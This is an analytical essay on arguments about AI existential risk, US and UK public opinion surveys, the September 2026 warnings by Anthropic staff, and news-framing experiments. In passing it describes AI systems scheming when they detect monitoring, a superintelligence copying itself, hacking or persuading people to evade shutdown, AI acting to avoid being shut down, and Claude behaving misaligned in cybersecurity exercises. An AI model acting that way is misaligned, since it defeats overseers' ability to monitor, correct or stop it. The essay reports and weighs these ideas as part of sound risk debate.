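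This is a good answer to people who picture AI as a resentful slave, but many of the researchers who worry about AI are worried about indifference. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares this to people keeping pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Deception doesn't require feelings either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that an unconscious system could still scheme if it can tell when people are monitoring it and plan accordingly. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably non-conscious AI would be safer because it would have less reason to act in its own interest, but it still accepts that alignment and safety problems would remain.

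Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would share sub-goals such as survival. Heylighen argues that no physically possible computer could evaluate every option against a complete measure of value. People can't do that either, but they still save money and make allies because money and allies help with almost any plan.

Selecting AI for usefulness may also favour systems that keep going when they meet an obstacle. In cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude behaved in ways the company called misaligned, but it pursued nothing beyond the exercises it had been given, and in some cases it tried to stop. Heylighen could fairly cite this as evidence that AI has no goals of its own, but it is also evidence that AI can do harm without such goals.

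The resentful robot is probably what many people have in mind when they call the danger science fiction. As it stands, this is barely an argument, because appearing in a film makes an event neither more nor less likely. (Films may make it easier to imagine, which is a reason to distrust a vivid fear as well as a quick dismissal.)

Truong and colleagues reconstruct a more developed version from a podcast interview with the investor Marc Andreessen. He considers the claims unfalsifiable, and also contradictory, because they involve an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it. The contradiction disappears if an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist understands a victim's wishes without sharing them. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, but researchers can test some of its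 premises, such as whether AI systems try to avoid oversight.

### Urgency and distraction

Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent than AI may mean that it is more likely, closer or worse. Any of these could be true, but each supports giving AI less attention, not ignoring it. To conclude that AI is not worth worrying about, the speaker also has to assume that attention is scarce and that AI would take too much of it.

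Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend that assumption in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and Richards and colleagues think that making extinction from AI a global priority would take resources away from problems like surveillance and the effects of AI on workers. They compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends relatively little. Measures to prevent extinction may also conflict directly with measures to address other problems. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but could make it harder to keep AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

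Richards and colleagues still want some research on existential risk to continue, so their dispute with the 2023 extinction statement is about how high a priority that risk should be. The answer depends partly on forecasts of how likely extinction is, and also on values, such as how much weight to give people who haven't been born yet.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a stronger claim that often appears in the press, the distraction argument:

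1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to do the same with legislation.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. Investment did rise, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the first premise predicts. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, work to remove bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

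This evidence shows that present harms haven't dropped off the agenda. It can't show how much attention they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is the comparison needed to tell whether talk of extinction distracts from them. (One co-author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.) Survey experiments can answer the narrower question of whether reading about extinction makes individuals care less about present harms. But even proof of a distraction would only be a reason to talk less about existential risk, and would have no bearing on how large the risk is.

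### Human frailty and checkpoints

Many people say that they worry about humans and not about AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the argument from human frailty, where frailty includes ignorance, recklessness, selfishness and poor regulation:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only through human frailty.
2. So reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them.
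4. Therefore, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which AI takes over.

The last step follows only if society can deal with the relevant frailties without studying those scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it can, because someone has to work out which frailties could lead to a takeover.

The first premise also has a problem, because several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. Failing to foresee the combination could be called a frailty, but if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is a good reason to regulate how people build and use AI, but not to ignore other sources of risk.

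The checkpoints argument holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, much as one of Rethink Priorities' respondents did. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

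Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would probably fail, because it could copy itself, hack into systems or persuade people to help it. This reply depends largely on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. A dangerous but less capable system might be unable to do these things, and then the off switch would work.

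They think the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build the system, is more promising, but it works only if people recognise the danger in time and cooperate. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed. The argument shows that people will have chances to intervene, but its conclusion holds only if they use those chances.

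### Arguments for concern

Arguments for concern leave out premises just as often. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the comparison with a rival species into three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their cognitive abilities; humans will lose control of the future if another "species" surpasses them; and AI will be that species.

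The group also lists counterexamples. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no power over people. Humans may also owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn. But AI systems can store and share information too, so this last point isn't very reassuring.

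Richards and colleagues add that plants changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian and probably helped wipe out many species more intelligent than themselves. This suggests that one species can destroy another without being more intelligent, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence is harmless. They also argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips. People preserve pigs for a similar reason, yet pigs have little control over their lives. The superintelligence could also stop needing people if machines took over the whole supply chain, though Richards and colleagues think that is a long way off.

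A more basic weakness is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer how they build AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" for this reason, and leaves open whether developers will steer AI well enough.

One of the arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* addresses that question without mentioning species. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to achieve those goals. A reader can dispute each of these forecasts separately. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that "goal-directed" is a vague term. For example, the market may reward systems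 that complete tasks reliably, but that kind of goal-directedness wouldn't necessarily make them resist people.

Many experts are worried about AI, but an argument that cites their concern omits the experts who aren't. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an authority on how governments would respond to it. Expert opinion can't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it can support the more modest conclusion that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which most of Field's respondents accepted.

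The claim that technology always escapes control is false. Commercial aviation, for example, has become very safe. The weaker claim that people sometimes lose control of a technology is true, but it is a reason for caution, not for expecting the worst.

The opposite argument, that people have always panicked about new technology and things turned out fine, has the same weakness. It also overlooks that people can only look back on technologies humanity survived, so they would see a record of survival even if the danger had been large.

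### How low a probability deserves attention

Several of these disputes are about how likely a catastrophe is, but people who think it unlikely don't necessarily have a reason to ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely disregard it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A danger deserves attention if

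probability > cost of paying attention ÷ size of the loss.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price thinks the standard should be much stricter. He suggests the rate for commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 12,000 times that rate.

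Price therefore thinks people who want to set AI risk aside should have to provide much stronger evidence than people who want to look into it, just as an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing the risk as fearmongering without the expertise to rule it out.

The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a rate per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Scaling the shuttle standard strictly by the number of lives gives a far more extreme threshold. A 1 in 100,000 risk to seven lives has the same expected loss as a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion to eight billion lives. At that threshold, almost any imaginable disaster would need attention.

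Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Richards and colleagues make a similar objection, comparing the case for prioritising AI risk to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite penalty of hell outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely hell is.

Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if those probabilities deserve some trust, so his argument depends on the much simpler argument that experts are worried. Price's argument also justifies paying attention to AI risk more easily than it justifies any particular policy. Research and monitoring cost little compared with the possible loss. Halting AI development would cost much more, and its supporters would need to show that it would reduce the risk enough to justify the cost.

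### When a rule of thumb is good enough

Hardly anyone can check all of these claims themselves, so most people have to rely on rules of thumb. Judging from past experience works well when new cases resemble old ones, feedback comes quickly and mistakes are survivable. Someone who has used a voice assistant for years can predict quite well whether it will set tomorrow's timer, but that experience is a poor guide to a different kind of system in ten years, especially if a serious mistake might leave nobody alive to learn from it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, makes a related objection, that people who won't believe in superintelligence until they see it are assuming machines share the limits of living things.

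The more AI differs from earlier technologies, the less reliable precedents become, whether they are reassuring ("people always adapt") or alarming ("technology always escapes control"). Novelty is a reason to be less certain, and justifying either alarm or calm takes further evidence.

Trusting experts is reasonable when a layperson can identify them, when those experts have often been right about similar questions, and when they mostly agree. Price adds that people shouldn't doubt experts just because the message is unwelcome, and should be wary when the people dismissing a warning have interests at stake. The day before the *Challenger* launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and their own managers overruled them.

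Those engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Nobody has comparable expertise in whether future AI will escape human control, and it is harder to tell how people's interests affect what they say about it. An AI company might exaggerate the danger to make its product seem powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation.

When experts disagree this much, a lay person can give each side some weight instead of choosing one. Someone who is 90% confident in the sceptical forecasters (0.12%) and 10% confident in the concerned ones (20%) should put the chance of catastrophe at about 2%. To stay below 0.2%, they would have to be more than 99% sure that the concerned group is wrong. Equal trust in both groups gives about 10%, which is alarming but far from certainty. Choosing the weights is harder than doing the arithmetic, and someone who can't assess the arguments has to base the weights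 on whom they trust.

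## Information sources, trust and party loyalty

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people's views of that danger depend partly on what others tell them, but they can judge smaller failures for themselves. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. In it, 53% had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, slightly more than the 47% who had heard people say that AI makes things up.

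The same respondents were twice as likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society (49%) as for themselves (24%). Many are probably judging the danger to society by something other than their own experience, although the gap could also reflect people's tendency to assume that misfortune happens to others.

### News, social media and personal use

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that people's main sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. The pollsters also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The highest scorers relied mostly on science communicators and traditional news, and the lowest scorers on social media and traditional news. Age could explain some of this difference, because the high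 scorers were much older.

High scorers were also more worried. Among them, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who were already worried would tend to score higher, because the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The gap may therefore not mean that learning about AI makes people worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced tended to be less worried, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

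People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users had also heard more about AI, but hearing more didn't always go with less pessimism. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those aged 65 or over, and they were more negative (47% against 30%).

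A much larger survey also found less worry among people who use AI. For its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, with samples from every state. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with Claude users, by contrast, people whose occupations relied more on Claude were more worried about their jobs. Both findings can be true, because a job that overlaps with AI gives people a reason to worry, while people who dislike AI are less likely to use it.

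Some fears about AI seem to come from watching other people. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI said losing access tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Educators were among the most worried, and they may have been thinking of their students.

The influence of films and friends is harder to measure, because people may not remember where they got an idea. Few people think first of robots or science fiction when asked about AI, but films can still shape their ideas about it.

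### Whom people trust

Only 15% of the Public Record's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government was trusted by 19%, and the federal government and international bodies by 20% each. Independent experts were trusted most, but by only 43%.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject and published the results alongside its own policy proposals. But the low figure for AI companies is unflattering to Anthropic itself, and other polls also find suspicion of the industry. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought both.

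People who distrust an institution can still want it involved in the decision. In the Public Record, 71% of respondents wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, so at least half of all respondents wanted this without saying that they trusted the federal government to decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind scientific organisations and government regulators but not last. A person might want the companies to have a say because the companies know how their systems work, and still not trust them to decide alone.

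Trusting someone to decide is different from trusting what they say. Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, and university researchers were among the most trusted. One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 26% among those who scored highest on knowledge of AI's abilities. Those who scored lowest trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

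### How people see AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans how strongly they agreed with 13 statements about AI scientists, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the country and the respondent. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and again in February 2025 (1,716), and about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538). All samples came from a national panel recruited by random selection.

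Higher ratings in the table are more favourable.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
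| Variation in ratings that ideology accounts for | 2% | 17% | 31% |

People rated AI scientists as fairly competent, but doubted that these scientists share the public's values or can avoid unintended harm. The ratings didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negativity is more than a passing panic about a new technology, though one year is a short time to judge by.

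Ideology mattered much less for views of AI science than for views of climate science. Liberals rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap was smallest for AI scientists. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research.

### Media use and beliefs

Walter and colleagues also compared the ratings with how much people used eight kinds of media, including Fox News, centrist outlets and social media. Ideology and media use together accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 38% for scientists in general and only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. Media use added roughly 18, 21 and 5 percentage points, respectively, to what ideology alone explained. People who used social media more rated AI scientists slightly more favourably,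 which doesn't fit the idea that social media mainly spreads alarm about AI.

These figures show which audiences hold which views, but not why. An outlet may persuade its audience, people may choose outlets that suit their existing views, or something else, such as general trust in institutions, may affect both. The researchers measured media use in March 2023, so an opinion formed in 2025 can't have determined it. But a long-standing attitude could have influenced both media use and later opinions, and Walter and colleagues call for research into whether the relationship is causal.

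Eom and colleagues are less careful, writing that attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technologies "increased" support for AI research and its funding. They surveyed people only once, so their data can't show that anyone's support increased. People who find AI interesting may both read more about it and want more research. Education could also explain part of the pattern, since graduates were more supportive. To find out whether reading the news changes beliefs, researchers would have to vary what people read, or find an event that changed their reading for reasons unrelated to their views.

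### Is concern becoming partisan?

Views of AI risk divide much more along political lines in newer polls. According to YouGov, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

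Other surveys found almost no political divide. In October 2025, Travis M., writing for the research organisation Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The table below shows how the gap varies by question and date.

| Survey | Date | Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
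| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | Worried about job loss | 67% | 62% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned about *a technology* ending humanity | 46% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% |
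| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov | 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |

The studies mostly measure different things. Walter and colleagues asked what people think of AI scientists, and a liberal can think those scientists are competent and honest but still fear what companies or governments will do with their work. In the Annenberg survey, the same respondents showed a partisan gap of 22 points on regulation but only 5 on AI's impact. Democrats tend to favour more regulation in general, so the gap on regulation may have little to do with AI.

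Wording probably doesn't explain everything, though. Eom and colleagues and YouGov both asked whether the risks were very high or very serious, and the gap between the parties was 2 points in October 2025 and 24 points in September 2026. The pollsters and answer options differed, but 22 points is a large difference for wording alone to produce.

Walter and colleagues may also have measured opinion at a turning point. Before 2025, Pew had found Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats. By June 2025, the share of Republicans who were concerned had fallen 9 points since 2023 and the Democratic share had risen to match it. In the surveys of AI scientists, where liberals started out more favourable, the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. If liberals were souring on AI while conservatives warmed to it, both gaps would first shrink and then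 reverse. The low politicisation of early 2025 would then reflect two trends crossing rather than a lasting consensus. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of surveys, but it would reconcile most of them.

Party loyalty is one possible cause, since people often follow politicians they support on subjects they know little about. Differences in personal use are unlikely to explain much. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal. Even if regular use made people 25 points less negative, the full difference between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey, this 10-point gap in use would produce only about a 2.5-point gap in opinion (0.10 × 25).

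### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

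Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, and Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he criticised both companies. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) put the views of his post at 24.1 million within two days and described further warnings from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (The same person can account for several views.)

Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". They still think it would be reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. Critics reply that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Someone who distrusts AI companies could therefore take the warnings as marketing, or as an admission the companies would rather not make. The marketing explanation fits Coxon least well, because he gave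 up his job and, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), decided to leave the industry.

The polls from before and after the warnings are hard to compare:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US: destruction of humanity | 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely (The Argument, which published Jain's poll, May–June) | 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico's poll, reported by The Express Tribune, 13–15 September) |
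| US: concern about survival | 41% were concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, March) | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September) |

Each row appears to show a rise of more than 30 points, but the change of question could account for almost any share of it. "At least a moderate risk" is a much weaker claim than "likely", and "could threaten" is weaker than "will end". Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life hardly changed between March and September, but the warnings were about extinction, so any effect they had could easily be missing from those answers.

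YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry grew after the week of warnings, but it was already widespread. In May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impact. Ipsos (2026) also reported record anxiety about technology in Britain, which may be part of a longer trend.

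Even a perfectly matched pair of polls would leave the cause uncertain, because the change between them has several parts:

observed change = effect of the warnings + effect of other news + existing trend + differences in questions and samples + chance

The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists other news, including a proposed ban on superintelligence, announced on 3 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive that called for slower progress. Opinion can also shift without such warnings, as when opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points in the Annenberg survey between the spring and summer of 2026. Chance alone can also produce small changes. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share expecting a negative impact from AI ran from −7.2 to +2.4 points,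 although most of the same people answered both times.

The response to the 2023 extinction statement is also a reason for caution. In April 2023, the month before the statement, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2023). When the question was repeated in November, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause shortly before the April poll may have already raised concern, and a brief rise in the summer could have faded by November. British opinion seemed to respond more strongly, with a 10-point rise after the statement in the share who ranked AI among the top threats to humanity's survival (YouGov, 2023), but that poll asked a different question and was taken sooner after the statement.

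A survey already under way when Coxon resigned would give better evidence. If early and late respondents were otherwise alike, researchers could compare answers to the same questions from 7 September and 9 September, before most of the other news. This would capture only the immediate reaction. That reaction may have been small, since citing expert opinion has had only a weak effect in message tests, but reading a short text is very different from seeing a week of headlines.

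Researchers would also need to look at each party separately. According to SmarterArticles, President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and later called such fears a hoax. If the warnings alarmed Democrats while Trump reassured Republicans, the national average might barely change even though opinion had shifted in both parties.

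## Experiments on news framing

A poll taken before and after a week of alarming news can't show how much of the change the news caused. A survey experiment can answer a smaller version of that question, because researchers decide at random who reads what. Chance spreads age, party loyalty and existing worries roughly evenly across the groups, along with everything nobody thought to measure. The text is then the only systematic difference between them, so

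estimated effect = average answer of people who read the text − average answer of people who didn't.

Luck is less likely to explain the difference when the groups are larger. Random assignment makes the groups similar to each other, but not necessarily to the country as a whole.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a study without random assignment. Audience members at Harvard answered questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change during a single event. But some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and a comparison group that heard a different talk would have helped to distinguish this from a real change of opinion.

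### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

Part of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is that people who read about extinction become less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

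In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on some or all of these scales:

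- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it (February and June).
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years (May and June).
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened (May and June).

Hoes and Gilardi added the last two after February because they suspected that the capability question mixed them together. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings.

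| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
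| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four significant results even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests.

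The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nine of the ten estimates in the table are positive, including six of the seven for immediate risks. Only the February result is significant after adjustment, so *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms too.

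The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May. Distraction is plausible, since biased hiring software can look like a small problem next to human extinction. But the larger June experiment found a slight rise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not a small one. June also wasn't an exact repeat, because it included no British participants and people rated every statement in a category instead of just one. If both results are taken at face value, the average fall is less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

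Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. This is more cautious than their title, and fits the data better.

Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Without such a record, researchers can test dozens of outcomes and present whichever ones worked as their original predictions. A vague record does little to prevent this. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs of selective analysis, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. According to the paper's 2024 journal version, many preregistrations have no such plan or too little detail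 to constrain the researchers. Hoes and Gilardi published a plan for each experiment and documented what they changed from one experiment to the next.

The other headline finding, that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks, is open to question. Participants rated existential risks lower on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. As the LessWrong post points out, this may only mean that people think a catastrophe is less likely, and none of the three scales measures worry. The equal impact ratings are also odd, because one would expect people to rate a catastrophe as far worse than biased software. Perhaps participants gave a high score to anything serious.

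### Funding, regulation and the news agenda

Critics can accept these results and still think that warnings about extinction distract institutions from other AI risks. Freire and colleagues argue that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open how the warnings affect funding, regulation and institutional agendas. For example, a minister might remain as worried about bias as before but devote the year's only AI bill to superintelligence.

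An editor with space for one AI story might similarly choose one about existential risk over one about bias. Comparing people who read existential headlines with people who read about immediate risks captures the effect of that choice better than comparing them with people who read no headlines. According to the LessWrong post's reading of the published results, the existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If so, replacing a story about immediate harms with one about existential risk wouldn't make readers less concerned about present harms, at least in the short run.

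The same post quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He doubts that distraction has happened either in individuals' opinions or in the coalitions that try to influence policy. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

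Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. The UK's AI Safety Summit fits the critics' view better because it emphasised existential risk, although Swoboda and colleagues think it natural for an international summit to concentrate on global problems. Like their other evidence, these examples can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

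### Optimistic and pessimistic accounts of AI

Other experiments have tested whether hopeful or gloomy accounts of AI change what people want done about it. An early example from before ChatGPT, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), used a nationally representative online survey to compare a text that framed AI as "social progress" with one that framed it as "Pandora's box". People who read the "social progress" version were more supportive of AI. The study also varied the pictures, which included virtual assistants, personal robots and menacing AIs from films, but these made no difference to opinion. However, showing people a single film still is a weak test of how years of watching such films might affect their opinions.

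*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI or no statement. The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

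In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The table shows the effect of each statement in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when explaining why or why not | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
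| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but no more willing to sign anything. The optimistic and balanced statements made people slightly less willing to sign, mainly those who had no clear view of AI beforehand. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why politicians say so little about AI. Their subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad because it doesn't apply to the pessimistic statement, which is the one most like a campaign against AI.

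The statements mostly weakened people's existing views instead of reinforcing them. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic. This is partly expected, since someone who already agrees with a text has less room to move towards it.

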